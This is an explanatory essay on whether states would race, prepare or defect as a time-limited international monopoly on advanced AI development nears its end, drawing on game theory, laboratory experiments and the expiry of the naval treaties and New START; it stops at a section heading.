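# Racing and defection as an international monopoly on AI development nears its end

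## What an exclusive AI project is and why its end matters

An exclusive AI project is an international body with the sole right to develop artificial intelligence above a set level, while its member states forbid such work everywhere else. Most versions of the idea concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. Supporters want a single project because they expect a race between companies or countries to leave too little time for safety.

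A monopoly of this kind could be permanent, or it could have a sunset, which is a date or an event at which the exclusive right ends and members may develop frontier AI, the most advanced of its day, for themselves. A sunset makes the monopoly easier to accept, but states that keep the rules for eight years because everyone else does may behave differently in the ninth, when they know the rules will soon end.

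How well a state could do after a sunset would depend heavily on its compute and its access to model weights. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of an AI pause between two rival countries, defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory runs. Model weights are the numbers set during training that determine how an AI system responds to inputs. Training a frontier model takes months and an enormous amount of compute, but the finished weights can be copied onto a storage device. They can therefore end up in any country, while a data centre stays in the country that built it.

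### Two designs for a monopoly

The idea dates back to at least October 2023, when Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that one highly secure institution should do all AI research beyond a defined level of capability, and that its signatories should outlaw it everywhere else. They planned to enforce the ban by controlling compute, because every kind of AI needs chips, which are physical and easy to detect. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above a certain size, which a footnote suggests setting at 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Members would also keep a directory of advanced chips, and deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month, adopted the consortium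 as the world's only AGI project and combined it with a global cap on compute.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede the weak point in their plan, which is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. They propose lowering the threshold over time to compensate. They describe how the monopoly might begin, with national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries and then a treaty, but leave aside the plan's political feasibility. They give no date or procedure for ending the monopoly, and some of their rules suit a permanent institution. For instance, its scientists would sign clauses barring them from similar AI projects after they leave, but a member planning its own programme would want those scientists back.

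*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by Forethought in January 2026, is a tentative draft treaty in plain English with an ending written into its text. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, calls the proposal "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite organisation, and expects to be wrong about many of the specifics. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries essential to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later.

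Votes would be allocated by investment. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from frontier training, whether or not they join. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no vote. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

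Members could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP outside the project only if the project approved and they accepted oversight to check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The 10^27 limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the 2023 footnote, and the project could change it as methods improve. MacAskill wants "at least a short-term monopoly", mainly so that the developer can slow down, perhaps for a few months at a time, while AI is speeding up its own development.

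The draft treaty is an interim arrangement, and definitive arrangements must follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The five-year limit therefore applies if AGI arrives before 2040, and an expert committee would rule, if necessary, on whether it had arrived. Tying an agreement's end to a condition like this raises problems that a fixed date avoids. An interim treaty serves one of MacAskill's stated aims, which is to avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

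Strictly, the clause sets a deadline for a new agreement. It does not free the members to act independently, and the draft has no rule for what happens if they miss the deadline. A new agreement would also be hard to reach. Amendments to the treaty count as major decisions, and the United States, with 52% of the equity, could block any of them. If the definitive arrangements took the form of an amendment, eight founders would be negotiating with a partner that could veto the result, and they might reasonably plan for the deadline as a possible end to the project.

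### Where things stand in December 2026

No exclusive project exists. The current debate is about how fast companies should advance and what the United States and China can agree on. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers slow capability gains. The last of his three steps is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, and he takes seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) repeated his view that stopping or pausing AI altogether is infeasible and undesirable.

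Governments have taken smaller steps together. In September, Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Neither side has explained how the military pledge will work, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

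No international monopoly on AI exists to observe, so the evidence on how one would end is indirect. Some comes from laboratory experiments with repeated games, and some from the history of arms treaties that expired, a satellite monopoly whose members wanted their own satellites, and nuclear programmes that broke up. The historical cases can show that a behaviour occurs and how it unfolds, but not how likely it is with AI, because there are few of them and each differs from AI in important ways. A battleship, for example, takes years to build in a yard that other navies can watch. Mathematical models deal with AI directly, but their results depend on assumed numbers, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values the model assigns to a country's survival and its strategic control.

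### Preparation, breakout and collapse

Member states might do three quite different things as a sunset comes near, and "racing" is too loose a word for all of them.

Anticipatory preparation means getting ready, within the rules, to start a national programme at the sunset. A government might build power stations and data centres, train engineers, or run many models just below the threshold. MacAskill's draft would make some of this easy, since members would have the right to buy frontier chips. It would also be hard to object to, because inspectors would find no violation in a large data centre running ordinary commercial services, even if everyone could guess that it was meant for a national programme.

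Even a state that wants the monopoly to continue can benefit from preparing for its end. In discussing why the United States might join, Forethought lists threats that other countries could make, including building their own AGI programme. Countries could make the same threat when the interim treaty came up for replacement, and it would be stronger coming from one that already had the chips installed.

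Covert breakout is secret development that breaks the rules while they still apply, such as a hidden training run above the limit or work on stolen weights. A state caught in a breakout gives every other member grounds to stop complying, while a state caught preparing only has to explain itself.

Collapse is an unscheduled end with no agreed rules for what follows. A breach, a war or a dispute over money could cause it. MacAskill worries about one form of collapse, in which the United States creates AGI inside the project and then takes full control of the data centres, half of which would be on its soil. The draft therefore gives the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches, and splits the encrypted weights among the founders so that no government can run the models alone.

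The three behaviours reinforce one another. A state that prepares would need less time for a breakout, and it fears a collapse less. Its neighbours, who can see the construction, have to decide whether it is being prudent or starting to cheat.

### The payoffs

A small table shows the temptation. Gan labels a country's four possible results T, C, R and S, from best to worst. The table uses the values 5, 3, 1 and 0, which fit that order and make the arithmetic easy. The first number in each cell is for country A and the second is for country B.

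| | B complies | B breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 (both get C) | 0, 5 (A gets S, B gets T) |
| **A breaks out** | 5, 0 (A gets T, B gets S) | 1, 1 (both get R) |

If both comply, each gets 3, because neither loses ground to the other and the joint project does not have to rush. If A breaks out while B complies, A gets 5, because it gains a lead in a technology that may bring military and economic control, and B gets 0, because it falls behind. If both break out, they are in an open race and each gets 1.

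In Gan's version, the two countries divide strategic control in the same proportion whether they both race or both hold back. A race is still worth much less to them than restraint because it costs more and is more dangerous. In Gan's illustration, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both hold back, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

If the game is played only once, A does better by breaking out whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B complies, and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks out. The same is true for B, so both break out and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

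Whether AI has this structure is debatable, and the answer depends largely on how dangerous a lone breakout would be. A government gains nothing from winning the race if it then loses control of its AI. In Gan's formula, raising the chance of catastrophe from a lone breakout from 20% to above 34%, with the other inputs unchanged, makes breaking out alone worth less than mutual restraint. A government would then no longer be tempted to cheat a rival that complies, but it would still fear that the rival might not comply. Rival parties to the same treaty may therefore face different incentives if one side's leaders believe there is a serious risk of losing control and the other's do not.

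### Why the pressure grows near the end

Repetition can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that A and B play the game in the table once a year, and that after any breakout both countries race in every later year. The country that breaks out gains 2 points that year, since it gets 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 points in every later year, since it gets 1 instead of 3. With ten more years to come, it gains 2 points and loses 20. With one more year to come, it breaks even. In the last year, it gains 2 points and has no later losses.

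Both governments can make this calculation, and each knows that the other can. Game theorists therefore reason backwards from the last round (backward induction). If the governments expect a breakout at the end, cooperation can fail well before then.

The calculation keeps the prize for breaking out fixed at 5, but a real prize would probably change over time. A secret programme that starts in the second year of a ten-year monopoly must stay hidden for eight years to avoid a penalty. One that starts in the ninth year must stay hidden for only one year, after which its work is legal and it begins the open race ahead of everyone who waited.

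Members also have more reason to prepare for their own AGI programmes as the project's end nears. A data centre built for a national programme is a poor investment if the programme cannot start for eight years, because its chips will be obsolete by then, but a sensible one if the programme can start next spring. The project also becomes more likely to collapse, because a member that expects only two more years of benefit will put up with less to save it. Such a member may leave over a budget dispute or a suspected breach that it would have tolerated earlier.

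These pressures need not all peak on the last day. Gan cautions that the simple payoffs do not cover every way an agreement can expire. If the scheduled restart comes before a secret programme has caught up with its rival, the cheat never gets the full T, because the rival has also resumed development. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, the time left becomes too short for a secret programme to catch up at about month 32. A late cheat could still narrow the gap before the open race began, but it would risk exposure for a smaller gain when it could do the same work legally a few months later. A government in that position has more reason to start construction and order chips than to hide a training run.

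## Cooperation with a known last round: theory and experiments

The idea that a known end can undo cooperation from the start rests on a short argument. Suppose countries A and B play the game already described ten times, and both know there will be no eleventh round. In each round, a country either cooperates by complying or defects by breaking out. Each gets 3 if both comply and 1 if both break out. If only one breaks out, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

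The reasoning starts in round 10. No round follows it, so both countries defect, as they would in a game played only once. In round 9, A might threaten to defect in round 10 unless B cooperates now. But B knows that A will defect in round 10 anyway, so the threat gives B no reason to cooperate, and both defect in round 9 as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Each country ends with 10 points instead of the 30 it would have earned from ten rounds of mutual cooperation.

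The argument can also be put as a contest to defect one round sooner. If both countries plan to defect for the first time in round 10, each gets 28 points. If A first defects in round 9 while B keeps to the plan, A gets 3 points in each of the first eight rounds, then 5, then 1, for a total of 30. B can foresee this and move to round 8. A country always gains 2 points by defecting one round before the other rather than in the same round, but each time both move a round earlier, each loses 2 points.

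All this requires both governments to be rational and their rationality to be what game theorists call common knowledge. A must be sure that B is rational, sure that B is sure that A is rational, and so on without end. The number of rounds must also be common knowledge. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation.

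The classic reason to doubt backward induction is the chain-store paradox, which the German economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain has a shop in each of twenty towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop, and if it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that loses them both money. In the twentieth town there are no later competitors to deter, so the chain shares. Because it will share there regardless, a price war in the nineteenth town would deter no one either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. In theory, all twenty competitors open and the chain never fights. Selten accepted the logic but expected well-informed players to depart from it, because a few early price wars might well keep later competitors out. Trockel (1986) pointed out that formal analysis of Selten's model does not support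 this intuition.

In one response, Robert Rosenthal argued in 1981 that a player should assign a probability to every choice others might make later and reason backwards from those probabilities. A competitor who thinks the chain might fight, for whatever reason, may then stay out.

### Doubt about the other player

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt about the other player's strategy can keep two calculating players cooperating for most of a long game. In the model, B thinks there is a small chance that A always plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. In fact, A just wants as many points as possible.

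If A defects first, B learns that A is ordinary, and by backward induction both defect until the end. A therefore preserves B's doubt by behaving as a tit-for-tat player would. Even if B suspects that A is ordinary, it has a reason to cooperate until A defects, because it risks one bad round and stands to gain many good ones. Cooperation can survive even if B knows that A is ordinary, provided A is not sure that B knows, because B then benefits from pretending to be fooled.

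Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. On a scale where mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, let *a* be the payoff to a lone defector, *b* the payoff to its victim, and *δ* the chance that player A is a tit-for-tat player. If A is an ordinary player instead, it is certain to imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*δ*)/*δ* rounds remain. Payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for the victim convert to *a* = 2 and *b* = −0.5, so if *δ* is 10%, the formula gives 62 rounds.

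That guarantee does not cover a ten-round game, but the bound is loose, so cooperation may still occur there. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) use a simpler measure that compares only two plans: to defect always, or to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good. The measure is how likely the other player must be to follow the cooperative plan for that plan to be the better choice. It equals *ℓ*/(*H* − 1 + *ℓ* − *g*), where *H* is the number of rounds, *g* is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and *ℓ* is what it loses by cooperating with a defector. Both *g* and *ℓ* are in units of the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

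For the payoffs 3, 5, 1 and 0, *g* is 1 and *ℓ* is 0.5. With ten rounds to go, a country needs to believe there is only about a 6% chance that its rival is a conditional cooperator. The threshold rises to 20% with four rounds to go and 33% with three. With two, the country only breaks even if it is certain. A country can therefore enter a long agreement with very little trust in its rival, but it needs much more trust to keep complying near the end.

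Kreps and colleagues also considered a version in which each side thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to defecting alone. This is close to the AI case in which a government fears losing control of its own breakout and would rather nobody raced. Long cooperation is possible, but only if both sides have this doubt. If everyone knows that one side would rather break out alone, both defect throughout, even if the other might prefer mutual cooperation. Even when both sides have the doubt, cooperation is not assured, because each must also expect the other to cooperate.

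### When the last round can still punish

Backward induction rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because the last round has only one equilibrium, mutual defection. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. If the last round had two equilibria, one better than the other, the players could reward earlier cooperation with the better one and punish earlier defection with the worse one.

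Suppose, for example, that A and B can also turn to open hostility, with sabotage and trade bans, and that hostility is a country's best choice only if the other is hostile too. The final round then has two equilibria, an ordinary race worth 1 to each country and mutual hostility worth −2 to each. In a two-round game, the countries can agree to cooperate in round 1 and race in the ordinary way in round 2, with hostility to follow if either cheats. A country that keeps the agreement gets 3 + 1 = 4, while one that defects in round 1 gets 5 − 2 = 3, so cooperating in round 1 is rational even though both know exactly when the game ends.

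Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, players in a long enough game can come close to any average payoff that is possible in the game and gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, Smith (1995) worked out exactly when this result holds.

The weakness of this punishment is that it also hurts the innocent country. Each country would lose 3 points from hostility after a defection, so both would do better if they agreed to forgive it and race in the ordinary way. If they can foresee this, the threat of hostility won't deter defection. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, found that ruling out punishments that both players would agree to abandon can shrink the range of possible outcomes, in some games to a single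 one.

For an exclusive AI project, this result is more encouraging than the doubt about types, because governments can influence what follows a sunset. Members will still trade, negotiate and share borders after the exclusive right ends. If those who complied could expect a place in a successor agreement, or continued access to chips, the final year of the monopoly would no longer be the last round. Forethought's draft treaty creates an opportunity to offer such rewards, because it calls for definitive arrangements to replace the interim ones, but it does not tie any reward to compliance. The incentive would also have to survive renegotiation, since members might well decide that a cheat with a powerful AI system was too important to leave out.

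### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested these ideas by having people play the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. In a typical session, each person plays a game of, say, ten rounds against one anonymous opponent, then starts a new game against another. Experimenters can then see how people behave near the end of a game and how their behavior changes with experience.

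In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 economics and business students at the University of Bielefeld play 25 games of ten rounds. In each round, two cooperators earned 60 pfennigs each and two defectors earned 10 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 145 and the other player lost 50. Over the 25 games, the students learned first to cooperate and then to end cooperation. In what became the standard pattern, both players cooperated for at least the first four rounds, and once either defected, both defected in every remaining round. The share of pairings that followed this pattern rose from 18% in the first five games to 96% in the last five.

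The average round in which players intended to defect then fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth. By the final game, the average was 5.5 in one group of six students and 9.0 in another, and three students never intended to defect, on principle. Selten and Stoecker had to infer some of these intentions from written comments and stated expectations, because a player whose opponent defects first never reveals when they planned to defect.

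Selten and Stoecker left open whether cooperation would eventually vanish, and their model of learning suggests why the answer may be hard to predict. In the model, a player may move its planned defection a round earlier if its opponent defected first or at the same time, and a round later if it defected first itself. They computed the long-run result for a very large population in which players moved earlier with 10% probability after a simultaneous defection and later with 40% probability after defecting first. Raising the probability of moving earlier after an opponent defected first from 26.4% to 26.5% shifted almost all defections from the last three rounds to the first three. Cooperation in such a population could therefore look stable even when a very small change in how players learn would make it collapse.

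Other experiments seemed to contradict the drift towards earlier defection. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the average first defection moved later, from round 1.5 in the first of twenty games to round 5.5 in the last. They also tested the theory of Kreps and colleagues by telling some players that they had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat. Those players cooperated most, as the theory predicts. The theory fits other evidence less well. It implies that beginners should cooperate until near the end, but the Bielefeld students did not. And when Cox and colleagues showed players their opponents' past record, cooperation rose, even though the record should have removed the doubt about opponents that the theory uses to explain cooperation.

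Embrey and colleagues resolved much of the disagreement about timing. They reanalysed the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 players, and ran a new one with 212 students at New York University, who each played 20 or 30 games. The games lasted four or eight rounds, and the payoffs made cooperation either hard, with a large temptation to defect and a heavy loss for the victim, or easy. The table gives the results. The second column shows how likely a player must be to face a conditional cooperator for cooperation to be worthwhile, by the formula above.

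| Game | Chance needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a threshold strategy: they cooperate until a chosen round, as long as the other player does, and defect from then on. Because they no longer switch early on, their first defection comes later on average, as Andreoni and Miller found. But among pairs who cooperated in round one of the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier for every ten games they played. Cooperation unravelled from the end in a similar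 way in the other experiments with enough games to check.

The two middle rows of the table bear on why longer games produce more cooperation. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the hard eight-round game and the easy four-round game required the same chance of a cooperative opponent for cooperation to be worthwhile. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two games, although the eight-round game should have produced clearly more if people cooperate in long games because they cannot reason back through many rounds. What players can gain in later rounds seems to matter more than the difficulty of the reasoning, so very clever advisers would not necessarily make governments defect sooner. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel found that players' expectations of each other are generally accurate, and that players expect different behaviour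 in games with a known end than in games without one.

Unravelling can take far longer than a laboratory session. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and simulated 1,000 games. Cooperation soon fell below 10% in three of the four versions, but in the early rounds of the easy eight-round game, some cooperation remained when the simulation ended, though it was still declining. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had found something similar in simulated populations, where cooperation flourished for long periods before defectors eliminated it.

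In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) studied real people for longer, recruiting players online and bringing them back on twenty consecutive weekdays. The 94 who completed the experiment played up to 400 ten-round games each. For about a week, players began defecting in earlier rounds, as usual. One described defecting "first on the last round, then in the 9th, and finally in the 8th". After the seventh day, the day-to-day change was too small to detect.

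Mao and colleagues attribute this to a large minority, 36 of the 94 players, who almost never defected first. From the second day on, these players earned less than the rest but kept to their strategy. The other 58 learned that they had a good chance of meeting one of them, which made it worth cooperating until about round 8. In simulations without such players, cooperation unravelled to the first round. When they made up 40% of the population, it held for at least 4,000 games, and the tipping point was around 10%. A 40% share may not be typical, because the experiment's conditions favoured cooperation: the temptation to defect was modest, and players could guess that they would meet the same people again.

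### How far the results carry over to AI

In most of these experiments, players learn over many games to cooperate steadily until shortly before the end. A government would face the scheduled end of an AI monopoly only once, so the better comparison is with people's first games, which are much less orderly. In the three earlier ten-round experiments that Embrey and colleagues reanalysed, between 36% and 61% of players cooperated in the first round of their first game, and the first defection came on average between rounds 1.5 and 4.6. Beginners do not always do this badly, since Mao and colleagues saw over 80% cooperation at the start. Still, an AI monopoly might be at greater risk in its early years than the usual pattern of late defection suggests.

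Governments have some relevant experience, since they have negotiated arms limits before and can study how those ended. But they decide in groups, which may not help them sustain cooperation. In an experiment by Kagel and McGee, which Embrey and colleagues review, teams of two who discussed each move defected earlier than individuals did, and their cooperation unravelled faster.

The finding about resilient cooperators is the hardest to apply to an AI agreement. It depends on a large pool of players, in which enough are willing to be exploited that cooperation is worthwhile on average for everybody else. An AI agreement might depend on just two countries, and if one of them is looking for a chance to cheat, there are no other players to keep cooperation worthwhile for the other. Mao's cooperators also gave up only part of a payment of a few dollars a day, while a government that waited as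 a rival broke out might be giving up its security. Governments that comply to the end are more likely to do so because they think breaking out would endanger them than out of loyalty.

The experiments also give players no way to prepare, before the last round, for what comes after it, because players can only cooperate or defect.

The largest difference is that a breakout in AI might be decisive. Threats in a repeated game depend on a next round in which to carry them out. If A defects in round 4 of ten, it gets 5 points and then 1 in each of the six remaining rounds, for a total of 11, when cooperating to the end would have given it 21. But if the breakout gives A a lead that nobody can reverse, so that it gets 5 in every round from then on, its total is 35. Defecting then beats cooperating in any round, so the incentive to defect depends little on the known end.

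The centipede game comes closer to this situation, because a single move ends it. Two players take turns to stop or continue. A player does better by stopping than by continuing if the other would stop next, but does better still if both continue and the player gets another turn. By backward induction, the first player should stop at once. In McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment, fewer than 10% of first players did so even after ten games, although most players learned to stop earlier. People can evidently hold back from a move that ends the game, but in the laboratory, holding back too long costs only a little money, and the player can start again with a new partner.

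Only the risk of being caught in time can deter a decisive breakout. If detection turned the breakout into an open race from the beginning, a government facing the payoffs 3, 5, 1 and 0 would be deterred only if it put that risk above one half. An experiment by Friedman and Oprea supports the idea that speed matters. Cooperation rose dramatically when players could change their choices at any moment instead of waiting for the next round, because a defector could profit only until the other player reacted. Inspectors would have some months to find a frontier training run, but a state with stolen weights could skip the run.

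## Two arms treaties that expired: naval limits in 1936 and New START in 2026

A government, unlike the players in those experiments, can keep an agreement to its last day while preparing for what follows. Two arms treaties show this kind of preparation. The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships until the end of 1936, and New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until 5 February 2026. Neither created a monopoly, because every member kept its own fleet or arsenal, but both limited rivals' forces, and the rivals knew years ahead when the limits might end.

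### The end of the naval limits

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington treaty in February 1922. Their stated aims, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), were to help keep the peace and to "reduce the burdens of competition in armament". The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. In London in 1930, the five powers signed the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* and agreed not to start building replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936. France and Italy could still build some replacements that they had been entitled to start in the 1920s.

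The building pause ended automatically on 31 December 1936. The Washington treaty could end on the same day, but only if a member gave notice at least two years earlier. Otherwise, it would continue until two years after a member gave notice. One country's notice would end the treaty for all five members, who would then have to meet in conference within a year.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for the earliest possible exit. The treaty had been in force for just over eleven years. Time reported that week that the world had long expected the move.

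The United States had begun preparing nine months before. Its fleet had fallen well below the treaty ceilings, and in March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which authorised enough new ships to reach the ceilings but not exceed them. Because the act was public, Japan could see roughly how large the American navy would become if the ceilings stayed in force. Shipyards could also expect years of work from the act, and the United States would need those yards if the ceilings lapsed.

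Japan prepared in secret for the end of the limits. In October 1934, two months before giving notice, its naval staff asked for designs for a battleship with guns of about 18 inches. The designers worked through more than twenty versions and settled on a ship of over 60,000 tons. Japan laid down the first, the Yamato, in November 1937, ten months after the limits ended, and it entered service in December 1941. The treaty banned building or acquiring ships above the limit but not designing them, so Japan could do more than two years of design work without breaking the rules.

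Britain ordered two battleships, the King George V and the Prince of Wales, in July 1936 and laid both down on 1 January 1937, the day after the pause ended. To start that promptly, the navy had to choose the ships' guns before it knew what limits its rivals would accept.

Those limits came from a replacement treaty, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which Britain, the United States and France signed in March 1936. Japan had walked out of the conference that January, and Italy refused to sign. The three signatories gave up the ceilings on total tonnage but kept limits on individual ships, and promised to send each other the details of every ship before laying it down. Battleships could still displace up to 35,000 tons, but their guns could now be no larger than 14 inches. The treaty was to last until the end of 1942, and Britain undertook to start consultations on its replacement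 in the last quarter of 1940, but war broke out before then.

The three governments knew that Japan might ignore their limits, so they included provisions for loosening them, later called the escalator clause. The gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted 14 inches by April 1937. Japan refused. The United States had not yet laid down its new battleships and switched them to 16-inch guns. Britain, which already had two ships under construction, kept to 14.

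After notifying and consulting the others, a member could also exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty built a larger ship. In February 1938, the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and Japan would not tell them. They invoked the clause, and in June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons, which the United States used for its Iowa class. The clause let them agree on a new common limit when they might otherwise have dropped limits altogether. But they had to choose it without knowing what Japan was building, and it was much too low to match the Yamato.

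### How much the expiry date mattered

The expiry date clearly affected when countries acted. Britain had no other reason to lay down two battleships on New Year's Day 1937, and Japan timed its notice so that it could leave the treaty as early as possible. It is harder to show that the date made any country want more ships.

Much of the pressure came from events unrelated to the treaty's timetable. The Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, and Japan announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations. Germany, which had never joined the Washington treaty, was rearming. Italy was already cheating while the limits still applied. In October 1934 it laid down two battleships that it declared at 35,000 tons and built at more than 40,000. The British ships were a response to Germany and Italy as well as Japan. They would have been legal even if Japan had stayed in the Washington treaty,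 which allowed Britain to replace its old battleships once the pause ended.

Historians emphasise different parts of this history. In *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974), Stephen Pelz treats the failure to replace the naval limits as an important cause of the Pacific war. Once the race began, Japan's admirals could expect a few years of relative strength before the United States outbuilt them, which gave them a reason to fight early. Sadao Asada, in *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006), puts more weight on a struggle inside the Japanese navy, in which officers who had resented the treaty's ratios since 1922 gradually displaced those who defended them. The ratios would have angered these officers even if the treaty had had no end date.

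The two accounts are compatible. Politics in Tokyo explains why Japan wanted to leave, and the end of the limits explains why its rivals' plans became more dangerous to it afterwards. The clause mattered mainly because it let Japan leave legally. Under a permanent treaty, Japan would have had to break it openly, build in secret or stay. Given what it had already done in Manchuria, it might well have left anyway.

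The two years of notice gave the other members time to negotiate a replacement and order ships, but they also gave Japan time to finish most of its design work before any rival could legally respond with a larger ship. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects a similar problem with an AI agreement that has a fixed time limit. Developers who are confident that governments will not renew it can use the time before it expires to prepare for a larger effort.

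### The end of New START

New START took effect on 5 February 2011, for ten years, with the option of a single extension of up to five. Each side could deploy 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could have 800 launchers in all, counting those not in use. (Strategic weapons are the long-range ones with which each country could strike the other's homeland.)

The extension almost failed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the first Trump administration held few constructive talks for three years. In late 2020 it offered a short extension if Russia accepted a freeze on warheads and new verification measures, and Russia refused. Joe Biden agreed to the full five years with Vladimir Putin two weeks after taking office, just before the treaty would have lapsed. The treaty allowed no further extension, so both governments knew from then on that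 the limits could outlast 5 February 2026 only through a new agreement or voluntary restraint.

In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine, and Britain and France to join any future talks. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States followed. Until then, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, 2026).

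The limits largely held after these checks ended. The US State Department was confident that Russia engaged in no large-scale activity above them in 2024, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. For its last three years, the treaty was therefore close to a pair of unilateral promises, and each side monitored the other with its own satellites and intelligence.

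### Stored warheads

New START limited deployed warheads but not those in storage. The United States has about 1,770 deployed and 1,930 in reserve, which it calls a hedge against technical or geopolitical surprises. Russia has about 1,796 strategic warheads deployed and 810 in storage, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Many missiles on both sides carry fewer warheads than they could. Either country can therefore expand its deployed force without building new missiles or warheads, by loading warheads from storage onto the missiles it has. Specialists call this uploading.

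The table combines estimates from the Federation of American Scientists and Kristensen and colleagues.

| Where the warheads would go | United States could add | Russia could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Hours to weeks |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | Months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Up to several years |

American submarines could in theory carry 800 to 900 more warheads. Planners would probably add only about half that many, because if every missile were full, a commander who wanted to fire a few warheads would have to fire eight. Bombers are the quickest way to add warheads, and New START barely restricted them. It counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons it could carry, so a country could have loaded its bombers without changing its official total.

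Each side could legally keep stored warheads, some of them as replacements for faulty ones. The stored warheads also gave each side a way to expand its deployed arsenal as soon as the treaty ended. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists estimate that the deployed arsenals would nearly double if both countries loaded everything they could, though they consider this highly unlikely.

The United States took further steps before the expiry. In 2023, a bipartisan commission set up by Congress recommended preparing to deploy more warheads. In June 2024, Pranay Vaddi, the senior White House official for arms control, said that the country had to be "fully prepared to execute" an increase if the president ordered one. The administration did not order one. In July 2025, seven months before the treaty expired, Congress provided $62 million towards reopening submarine missile tubes that the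 navy had closed to comply with New START. The work could start after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the expiry. Like Britain when it ordered two battleships in July 1936, Congress was acting legally and preparing for the end of the limits.

### From the 2025 offer to December 2026

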